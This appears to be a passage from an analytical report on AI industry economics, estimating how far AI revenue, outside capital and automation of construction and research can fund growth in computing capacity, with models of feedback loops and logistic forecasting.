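Anthropic's customers only recently began to cover its computing bill:

| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 151% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3 billion | about 65% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6 billion | about 50% |
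| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under 60% |

The last compute figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the earlier ones are based on press reports that Epoch AI collected. The quarterly revenues come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) analyse the prospectus.

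Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

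OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its revenue in its best quarter so far.

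The two revenue figures are not quite comparable because, when someone buys tokens through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its share.

### Counting each dollar once

Both developers rent most of their hardware, so several companies can count the same dollar as revenue. Suppose customers pay a developer $100, the developer pays $60 of that to a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $50 of the $60 on chips. The developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker together report $210 of revenue, but customers paid only $100, and only $50 of that went into new hardware.

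To avoid double counting, we should count revenue only where the final customer pays and investment only where somebody buys equipment. The research firm Exponential View removed duplicate revenue and estimated that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites this figure and puts Anthropic and OpenAI together at $105 billion by August.

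Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that "a handful" of the largest cloud companies expect to spend $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The two sources may cover slightly different groups of companies, and some of the spending is not on AI. OpenAI's $50 billion and Anthropic's $10 billion a quarter are mostly rent on equipment that these totals already include.

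Even if the industry spent all $175 billion on hardware, that would cover only about a fifth of the $800 billion.

### The formula with 2026 figures

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. If each Nvidia B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, counting cooling and the rest of the server, a gigawatt can power half a million of them, or about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. That makes p about $30,000 per H100-equivalent.

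About 25 million H100-equivalents were probably in service in June 2026, assuming that chips take a quarter to install and that sales kept growing at their recent pace. Dividing $175 billion by 25 million gives a v of $7,000. Half is a fairly generous guess for σ. Anthropic spends just under 60% of its revenue on compute, and part of that pays for electricity and upkeep.

The table uses two values of δ for five-year chips: 1% while most of the stock is new, and 20% once it stops growing.

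| Share reinvested, σ | New capacity per year, σv/p | Growth with δ = 1% | Growth with δ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 11% | −8% |
| 100% | 23% | 22% | 3% |

Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a continuous growth rate of 96% a year. Reinvested AI revenue therefore accounts for roughly an eighth of the growth.

Outside capital and cheaper chips supply the rest. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so a unit that costs $30,000 now would have cost about $39,000 a year earlier. At a growth rate of 96%, the industry adds 24 million H100-equivalents a year, which cost about $720 billion:

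| Source of new capacity | H100-equivalents per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvested AI revenue, at last year's prices | 2.2 million | 9% |
| Outside capital, at last year's prices | 16.2 million | 68% |
| The fall in prices since last year | 5.5 million | 23% |

The $720 billion comes from chip counts and construction costs, but it is close to the $800 billion that the cloud companies expect to spend. This is some evidence that p is about right.

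The same numbers give a rough value for the feedback coefficient. A unit that adds 0.12 units a year for five years pays for about 0.6 units before it retires. This is below 1, so AI revenue alone could not maintain today's stock at today's prices. But if outsiders bought a fixed amount of hardware every year, AI revenue would add to their purchases, and the stock would eventually settle at about 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the level those purchases alone could maintain.

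The coefficient is sensitive to prices, though. If hardware keeps getting 30% more cost-effective each year and each unit still earns $7,000, a unit's revenue pays for about 1.06 new units over its life, and the feedback can sustain growth without outside funding. But competition would probably pass some of the saving on to customers, which would lower v. These estimates can only place the coefficient somewhere around 1, where Cohen's model is hardest to use for forecasting.

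The $7,000 is also an average over all AI chips, including many that are used to select advertisements and rank videos, whose earnings are counted as advertising revenue instead. Anthropic and OpenAI earn more per chip. Together they had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and, if that number was growing fourfold a year, about 7 million by August 2026. Their combined revenue was $108 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, or nearly $16,000 per H100-equivalent. Half of that would support growth of about 26% a year before wear, and each unit would pay for about 1.3 others in its lifetime. This revenue could maintain a fleet of that size and slowly enlarge it, but could not come close to quadrupling it every year.

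### Does each unit earn more or less as capacity grows?

If revenue per unit of compute (v) stays constant, doubling capacity doubles the money for building more. In 2026 v moved in different directions at different companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to just over $40 billion in the year to August. If its compute grew about fourfold, as Epoch AI expected, each unit earned roughly a quarter less than a year before. For OpenAI and Anthropic together, annualised revenue grew 3.5-fold between January and August while compute grew perhaps 2.4-fold, so each unit earned almost 50% more, with nearly all of that gain coming from Anthropic.

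Revenue rose as the 0.8th power of compute at OpenAI and as about the 1.5th power at the two companies combined. Both figures overstate the returns exponent φ, because the models also improved during those months. A developer that doubled its chips but kept selling the same model would have earned less per chip than these figures suggest.

Price cuts have begun to offset some of Anthropic's revenue growth. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively and its revenue grew by nearly half in the same quarter, although it had also released better models.

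Better hardware and software leave much room for such price cuts. Each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so an operator with enough customers could charge 44% less for the same work and still earn as much per chip.

You and Bye describe two ways to read the surge of early 2026. The first is that it was a one-off, because coding agents became good enough for serious use around the end of 2025 and programmers adopted them all at once. ChatGPT set off a similar jump in 2023, after which OpenAI's revenue growth slowed to threefold a year. The second is that each new level of ability may open another market, so that growth is a series of stacked S-curves. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which fits the first reading better. But 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year, and one slower quarter is not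 enough to show which reading is right.

Cheap models could also hold v down. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models, whose developers spend exponentially more on training, with models trained on a fixed budget, which improve only through better hardware and algorithms. It proves that the performance gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper bound, such as the percentage of tasks done correctly. On many unbounded measures, such as the length of the longest task a model can manage, the gap never closes. One of the paper's examples is a software engineer who checks the AI's code every few hours. Once the cheap model is right nearly every time, the engineer has little reason to pay for a better one. An engineer who wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible will keep paying for the better model.

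Routine work should therefore get cheaper until its price is near the cost of running a chip, and revenue per chip will depend increasingly on whether developers keep finding harder work that customers value. However, the theorem describes the long run and is little help in estimating v in 2027.

### Where the outside money comes from

In the first years of the boom, large technology companies could pay for most of their AI hardware with profits from advertising, software and ordinary cloud services. But in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company past that point has negative free cash flow and has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

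Technology companies have been raising outside capital on a large scale. Ma lists $40 billion of debt at SpaceX and $25 billion at Microsoft, as well as plans by Oracle to raise $20 billion and by Meta to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Meta told its shareholders it would be prudent to raise the money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market".

Younger companies often borrow with help from their suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows one such deal, for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips that Anthropic will use:

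1. Anthropic promises to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for this one purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks, in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
3. It buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or sell the equipment, and then covers most of what the lenders are still owed, up to $29 billion.

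Broadcom's promise covers $30 billion of the debt. Most of that carries 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and is repaid last, and its lenders wanted 8.5%. Google similarly guarantees the rent on five data centres, whose developers borrowed another $15.2 billion.

The higher rate makes little difference. Repaying $30,000 over five years costs about $7,100 a year at 5.75% and $7,600 at 8.5%. Either is more than the average H100-equivalent earns in a year, even before electricity and staff costs. At Anthropic and OpenAI, half of each unit's revenue is nearly $8,000, which is just enough to cover either payment. Lenders' willingness to lend therefore depends mainly on what they expect v to be over the next five years.

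Critics call such deals circular because the supplier helps to pay for its own sales. This can be sound, since carmakers also lend to their customers, but the guarantees are most likely to fail together. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying, second-hand chips would sell for little, and Broadcom would lose orders from other customers just as lenders called on its guarantee. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

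### Is the money running short?

Ma cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, but can expect at most $3.6 trillion from businesses and consumers. Ma reports that OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion in its latest funding round, secured about $11 billion and cut the target to $20 billion. Ma also reports that the credit-rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook for Meta from stable to negative because of Meta's negative cash flow and uncertain spending plans, and that a senior lender at a large European bank said the bank was close to the most it could lend to the sector.

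Gartner's gap is easier to judge as a difference in growth rates. If AI revenue is $175 billion in 2026, it must grow about 75% a year to total $3.6 trillion from 2026 through 2030, and 2.3-fold a year to total $8.5 trillion. The faster rate is still below that of the two leading developers, whose combined revenue has grown at least threefold a year since 2024. But it would bring the industry's revenue close to $5 trillion in 2030 alone, around 4% of the world economy. Gartner is in effect forecasting that growth will slow soon and sharply, as it has in nearly every other industry of this size.

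Owners of computing hardware see few signs of weak demand. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is "largely sold out through 2027" and that prices for its older chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle kept its AI chips busy 97.9% of the time and renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium. CoreWeave's chief executive reportedly expects chips bought four years ago to earn more in 2027 than in any previous year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these chips have a useful life of only two or three years.

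Strong borrowers can also still raise money. Bank of America's analysts think capital is ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects that a supplier guarantees. Epoch AI says lenders arranged much of the nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion before its revenue rose sharply. In November, Anthropic reportedly priced its IPO at a level that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that the price was above the expected range and that the sale could raise about $68.5 billion. Of this, $26 billion was to come from a group of technology companies that includes Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD. Google, Nvidia and AMD also supply Anthropic's computing systems, so the sale is weaker evidence of independent confidence than its size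 suggests.

Lenders can be reluctant even when chips are sold out, because tenants are competing for hardware that exists now, while lenders have to guess what hardware that comes online in 2028 will earn by 2033. A shortage of capital would keep rents high for a while, because fewer new chips would be available as alternatives to the old ones.

Growth could also slow without lenders withdrawing. If the cloud companies' spending rises by only a quarter in 2027, from $800 billion to $1 trillion, and chips improve by 30% per dollar, additions to capacity would be about 1.6 times as large as in 2026, instead of 2.5 times. Installed compute would then double in 2027, instead of growing 2.6-fold as it would if the trend continued.

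The AI industry as a whole can't afford to quadruple its computing power every year, as OpenAI recently has, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year. If chips improve by 30% per dollar each year, it would have to triple. From a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of world output.

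### Earnings and expectations

On a strict count, AI revenue pays for around an eighth of the hardware that the industry is adding in 2026. The rest of the money comes from other sources, such as Meta's advertising profits and pension funds' savings, and nearly all of it is invested in the expectation of future AI revenue.

The strict count understates the influence of revenue, because investors watch it closely. Anthropic's rapid growth allowed it to sign contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and its suppliers are already building capacity based on these contracts. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due by September 2027 and a further $378 billion by the end of 2030. The later payments average about $116 billion a year. If compute continues to take about 60% of revenue, Anthropic will need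 roughly $195 billion in revenue a year to meet them, nearly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

This leverage works in both directions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. News that it had cut its fundraising target followed within weeks. Other factors may have contributed to the cut, but a shortfall like this can remove far more money from construction than the missing revenue would have supplied.

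In the building equation, s is about 0.12 a year if only reinvested revenue counts and close to 1 if outside capital moves in step with revenue. The higher value describes 2026 reasonably well. If outside investment per dollar of revenue fell by half, capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. If outside investment stopped altogether, growth would drop to about 11% a year and turn negative once the chips from the boom began to wear out, unless revenue had risen or hardware had become much cheaper by then.

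## What would change if AI systems did the work of building capacity?

Money from AI customers can pay for electricians and chip-making machines, but training more electricians and building more machines takes time. If AI systems built the capacity themselves, it could grow without waiting for people to be trained. The returns exponent φ might then rise to 1 or above, because a larger AI population would also be a larger workforce.

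In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops, in which AI could write better software, design better chips or, with the help of robots, build more chips. They expect automation to arrive in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it.

### What AI does at each stage in late 2026

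Automation has gone furthest in software. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The gain in useful work is probably much smaller. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluator METR estimated it at 1.4 to 2 times. People still set the direction of research and fix the hardest bugs, but they are losing their lead in judgement. In a comparison of research decisions in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

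If the compute per instance (q) stays fixed, better software doesn't change K, but it makes each instance more useful for designing chips and planning construction.

Chip designers have used machine learning to arrange circuits since about 2020, when Google began using it for its TPUs. Engineers still decide what a chip should do, check the design and approve it for manufacture. Davidson and colleagues expect this work to take longer to automate than software development, partly because experts pass much of their knowledge directly to apprentices, which leaves little for an AI to train on. Testing a new idea also often requires a physical experiment.

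In a modern chip factory, overhead vehicles already carry the wafers and software schedules the machines. But technicians install and repair those machines, and thousands of construction workers put up the building.

AI has changed power supply and construction least. Software helps with drawings, schedules and grid studies, but people pour the concrete and pull the cable. Officials and utility engineers decide on permits and grid connections, so an applicant who uses AI to finish the paperwork in a day still has to wait for their decision.

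Robots could eventually do the physical work, including building more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the difficulty of controlling them has held them back, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century. But someone had to program every motion in advance. Robots that learn from recordings of people can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are still far from being able to wire a substation.

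Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even on a 40-hour week, it would take only about six months. Binder leaves out repairs and assumes the robot can do the whole job.

### What happens when one input stays scarce

Suppose that building capacity takes two kinds of input. AI systems can supply or reproduce one kind, so it grows in step with N. The other kind, F, stays fixed. It might be specialist electricians, or sites with a grid connection. A common production function in economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, gives

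dK/dt = B × N^α × F^(1 − α)

Here B is a constant and α is the automated share of inputs, measured by cost. Doubling both inputs doubles the building speed, because the exponents add up to 1. Doubling N alone multiplies it by 2^α, so the returns exponent φ equals α. It stays below 1 until builders can reproduce every scarce input, so automating every job isn't enough to raise it to 1 if grid connections remain scarce.

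The Cobb-Douglas function is generous, because it lets a builder make up for any shortage with enough of something else. No number of robots makes up for a missing transformer. A less forgiving function gives the building speed, as a multiple of its starting value, as

1 / (α/n + 1 − α)

where n is the number of instances as a multiple of its starting value. However large n becomes, the speed can't exceed 1/(1 − α), which is double the starting speed if half the inputs are automated and ten times the starting speed at 90%.

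The example population from earlier sections has 1,000 places and builds 500 a year. If 20% of its places wear out each year, the two functions give:

| Inputs automated | Building speed at 100 times the instances, easy substitution | Same, hard substitution | Ceiling, easy substitution | Ceiling, hard substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 2 times | 6,250 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 63 times | 9 times | 9.5 million | 16,000 |
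| 100% | 100 times | 100 times | none | none |

At 90% automation, the ceiling is either 9.5 million or 16,000, depending only on how easily builders can work around the tenth of the work that isn't automated. When substitution is hard, φ falls from 0.9 to about 0.08 by the time the population has grown 100-fold. An analyst who measured φ early in the boom and treated it as constant would overestimate the ceiling by a factor of about 600.

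Binder answers this objection by arguing that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. He expects machines to have taken over the remaining tasks by then. This is persuasive for general labour but less so for rare skills, and it doesn't help when the scarce input is something other than labour. Twenty-fold growth also isn't very much for computing hardware, since installed compute would grow that much in a little over three years at the 2026 rate of 2.6-fold a year.

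### How fast could a fully automated industry grow?

Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to estimate how fast the economy could grow at 100% automation. He applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand when it reinvests its output. With robots and chips in place of workers, Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

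The estimate assumes no new technology, which makes it cautious in one respect. It also assumes AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, and Binder says current systems are not close to that.

Yearly doubling is slower than the present growth of installed compute, but the AI industry can't keep drawing money, factory space and electricity away from other uses indefinitely. An economy that doubled every year and kept improving its chips' performance per dollar by 30% a year would add computing power at about today's pace. The first effect of automated construction might therefore be to keep K growing at its present rate after that growth would otherwise have slowed.

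The transition would also start slowly. In Binder's simulations, total production takes several years to double because the economy starts with few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. At present growth rates, the power needed by each year's new AI chips would increase about eightfold in those first four years. AI would therefore need a rapidly growing share of the world's electricity even if robots were building the power stations.

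Chip factories are another slow step. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI investment and economic growth feed each other, cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. If factories take two years to build, doubling chip output every year from new factories alone requires three under construction for every one in operation. Builders can do this if they start early enough, but somebody has to pay for the new factories before they produce anything.

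In *GATE*, haste costs money. Let x be the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. The cost of adding it, relative to the normal price, is

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

The parameter a sets the size of the penalty, and χ sets how steeply it rises. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and an invented value of 1 for a, new compute costs 2.3 times the normal price when the additions equal the existing stock, and 4.3 times when they are twice the existing stock.

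The penalty depends on the growth rate, not the size of the stock, so it lowers s, the pace of building, but can't hold φ at or below 1. If spending rose as the 1.5th power of the stock, the penalty would reduce the effective exponent to 1 + 0.5/3, or about 1.17, which would delay the singularity but not prevent it. (This is a new derivation from *GATE*'s cost formula.) A fixed construction delay removes the singularity altogether. *GATE* turns lead times into a cost, so very rich builders in the model may be able to build faster than factories allow.

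Land is a milder constraint if builders can economise on it. *GATE* lets users include a fixed input, such as land or natural resources. If land made up 5% of costs and substitution were easy, φ would be 0.95, and after a thousandfold expansion capacity would still be growing at 71% of its original rate, before subtracting wear. Binder similarly argues that minerals would do little to slow growth even if mining became much more expensive, because it is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

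Heat sets a harder but distant limit. *GATE* caps usable computing power at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, which is what chips of the highest theoretical efficiency could perform with 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, or around 80 times the energy that humanity uses now. The cap is about 270 million times the computing power in service in mid-2026, and growth of 2.6-fold a year would reach it in 20 years. At the same growth rate, chips with the H100's efficiency would reach the energy limit in about 12 years.

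Forethought, which published the work of Davidson and colleagues, interviewed Binder and reports that his estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That is plausible for rules that add to costs, but greater efficiency doesn't help at a site where nobody may build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. Binder replies that the work would move to a more permissive state or country, which seems right for some of these projects. A country that wanted the hardware within its own borders would have to expand somewhat more slowly.

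### Can research push φ above 1?

Partial automation keeps φ below 1 only if doubling every input exactly doubles the output. Research can violate this condition because one improvement to a chip design benefits every chip a factory makes afterwards.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures the effect with r, the number of times output doubles when total research input to date doubles. Suppose a project has used 200 units of research input, produces 20 units a year and puts a tenth of them back into research. Its total input then grows by 1% a year. Once the total reaches 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units a year. If output has doubled to 40, a tenth of it supplies those 4 units and growth stays at 1%. If output has tripled to 60, a tenth of it supplies 6 units and growth rises to 1.5%. Growth therefore speeds up when r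 is above 1, which corresponds to φ above 1.

For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from historical data that suggest r was about 5. They assume that thinking makes up 60% of the research input and equipment the rest, which lowers r to 3 if AI supplies only the thinking. Better chips also make AI researchers more capable, which roughly doubles the figure. Davidson and colleagues then reduce it to about 4 because easy improvements run out and chips approach physical limits. On this estimate, φ could exceed 1 with 40% of the inputs still fixed.

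The usual objection is that research has diminishing returns, but research can become much harder and still have an r well above 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling transistor density on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density had doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5.

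The 60% figure is the weaker step. Past researchers had ever larger equipment budgets, so the historical record can't show what more thinking alone would have achieved. If new ideas had to wait for the same few test lines, r could fall well below 3.

Davidson and colleagues give rough odds that each loop would accelerate by itself once AI had fully automated it:

| Loop | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room before physical limits |
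|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to make new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The odds rise to 75% for software and chip technology together and to 90% for all three. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The high odds for chip production rest on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in robot technology pushes φ above 1. This holds if robots can reproduce everything they need. In the stricter example above, a missing tenth was enough to stop growth at 16,000 places.

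Davidson and colleagues describe acceleration as one part of an S-curve that flattens near physical limits. Before it flattens, they think effective compute, which includes gains from better software, could conceivably double every day or so. For chip production, they point to fruit flies, whose population, and therefore total number of brains, can double within days. They acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run other software. Flies also grow from yeast and sugar, while an advanced chip takes around three months to manufacture.

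### Thresholds for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could speed up with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. They work with elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their basic condition for acceleration is

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

- e₁ is the effect of better algorithms on the speed of further algorithmic improvement
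- e₂ is the effect of more capable AI on that speed
- e₃ is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability

To quantify the condition, they rewrite it as three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of capability to better algorithms, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. The third is the response of research effort to capability, which must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

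Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI after about 16 points of progress, or 9% per point. Meeting the condition over those points would have required a nearly 12-fold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet self-accelerating, though they think the return is rising.

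The conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, which the reported 9% already exceeds. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, would be only 4% per point, below both thresholds, and the available data can't settle which estimate is right.

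Cunningham and colleagues bring in hardware by adding economic loops, in which more capable AI earns more money and the money buys more compute. Acceleration then requires the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops to add up to more than 1. The strength of the part that runs from compute through capability and revenue back to new compute is the same quantity as φ. At 9% per point the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply more than about 0.44. OpenAI's revenue has recently grown as the 0.8th power of its compute. That exponent is above 0.44, but it overstates the strength of the economic loops because some of the revenue growth came from better software, which the software loop already counts.

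The economic condition assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more new compute. When memory chips are scarce, some of the extra money goes into higher prices instead. Faster progress in software also might not speed up construction. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from broad ones that the rest of the economy can use. A system could become very good at speeding up training runs without being able to help with ordering electrical transformers.

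*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* sets a similar threshold for capability. Let p be the percentage rise in the speed of improvement when capability rises by 1%. As with φ, a constant value above 1 leads to a singularity, while a value of 1 or less rules one out if resources stay bounded. The paper also splits p into contributions from algorithms, compute, data and energy. The contributions from compute, data and energy are each multiplied by how fast that resource grows relative to capability.

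Here is an example with invented numbers. Algorithms contribute 0.5, compute 0.3, data 0.1 and energy 0.2, and every resource keeps pace with capability. The total is 1.1, so a singularity is possible. If a shortage of power stations holds compute and energy to half that pace, the total drops to 0.85.

Under the paper's more detailed assumptions, money alone can't produce the explosion. If lenders limit borrowing to a multiple of a company's capital, finance always costs something, and suppliers charge more as orders grow, then capital grows at most exponentially, and compute grows no faster than capital in the long run. Research would have to provide the push above 1. The paper later measures each resource against capital instead of capability, a step that needs care because the two measures agree only if capital and capability grow at the same rate.

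Limits on power, cooling and memory bandwidth can also rule out a singularity in this framework, if the underlying gain from capability is no more than proportional. They don't rule out exponential growth fast enough to matter.

### Models that take hardware growth as given

Some recent models leave out the feedback. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies how a regulator could slow an AI developer without letting a rival overtake it. In the model, the developer's compute doubles every six months regardless of what it earns. If it stops capability research for a year, it returns with four times the compute and can follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its hardware instead of half, which frees three-eighths for safety research.

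That gain depends on how much compute grows during the pause. If the pause deterred customers and investors so that compute only doubled, the research schedule would take a quarter of the hardware, and the share freed would fall from three-eighths to a quarter. If compute didn't grow, the pause would free no hardware.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same growth rate in a model of competing developers. Unrestrained development takes 18 months in the model, and the rate is a reasonable assumption over that period because existing factories would make most of the chips. But a common rule that slows all the developers stretches development to 69 months, during which compute would grow nearly 3,000-fold. Somebody would have to pay for that hardware and build it while AI was improving more slowly than investors had hoped. The assumed rate could also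 be too low if capable AI helped to build data centres. The leading developer would then gain hardware as well as customers, which would make the race harder to slow.

### What would count as evidence?

The software threshold is the easiest to test. A developer could randomly assign two successive models to research teams and compare the results. Gains that stayed above 15% per index point would be evidence for acceleration, if algorithmic efficiency and research effort were still growing at about the same rate. Gains that stayed at a few per cent would be evidence against it, as would a growing share of research time spent waiting for experiments.

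For hardware, growth in installed compute is weak evidence that AI is expanding its own capacity, because outside money can also raise it. Compute per dollar is a better guide. If its rate of improvement rose lastingly from about 30% a year to 60% or more while AI was taking over design and construction, that would suggest automation had begun to expand capacity. A fall in the working hours needed to build each megawatt of data centre would suggest the same. If those figures barely moved while transformers, memory and electricians became more expensive, builders would be limited by inputs that AI can't yet reproduce.

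*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proposes statistical tests on records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores. One of its rules certifies that there will be no singularity if the physical limits hold and a test fails to show that p exceeds 1. With a few years of noisy data, the test could easily fail to detect a p of 1.2. A safer rule would require every plausible value of p to be below 1.

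Prices and employment are harder to interpret in the early years. Binder expects an industrial explosion to begin with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and possibly lead factories to hire more people. An ordinary investment boom looks much the same. The two would differ later, when robots made up most of the new workforce and construction kept accelerating after the supply of human builders had run out.

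## When does a moving limit make logistic forecasts misleading?

It would take years to gather evidence that AI is building its own capacity. Forecasters who can't wait that long often fit an S-curve to past growth and read off the level where it flattens. The forecast is misleading if that level can't be estimated from the early data, or if it changes after the forecast is made.

### Why early growth barely constrains the ceiling

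The ceiling K enters the logistic equation only through the fraction N/K, which is close to zero during most of the early growth. In the next table, population A is the running example, which starts with 10 members and has r = 0.5 per year and a ceiling of 1,000. Population B starts at 10.2 and has r = 0.475 per year and a ceiling of 10,000.

| Year | A (ceiling 1,000) | B (ceiling 10,000) | Difference |
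|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 2% |
| 2 | 26.7 | 26.3 | −1% |
| 4 | 69.5 | 67.8 | −2% |
| 6 | 169 | 173 | 3% |
| 8 | 355 | 436 | 23% |
| 10 | 600 | 1,056 | 76% |
| 15 | 948 | 5,592 | 490% |
| 20 | 996 | 9,317 | 836% |

For six years the two populations stay within 3% of each other. An analyst has to estimate both the growth rate r and the carrying capacity K from the same counts, and a slightly lower r with a much higher K produces almost the same curve. Counts of AI chips are uncertain by far more than 3%. The estimate for the end of 2025 was 12 million or 16 million H100-equivalents in service, depending on how long chips take to install.

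Only the gradual fall in the growth rate gives information about K. When population A reaches 100, a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has dropped from 0.50 to 0.45 per year. But if each count is typically off by 3%, a growth rate calculated from two counts a year apart is typically off by about 0.04, nearly as much as the drop.

Real growth also need not follow the logistic equation. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, study a wider family of S-curves:

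dN/dt = r × H(N) × N

H is a braking factor on growth that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In one example, H stays at 1 until the population reaches half its ceiling. Growth is exponential until then, so even perfect data from that period would give no information about the ceiling. Hardware construction could behave like this. For instance, a limited supply of grid connections may not slow builders much until the spare connections are gone.

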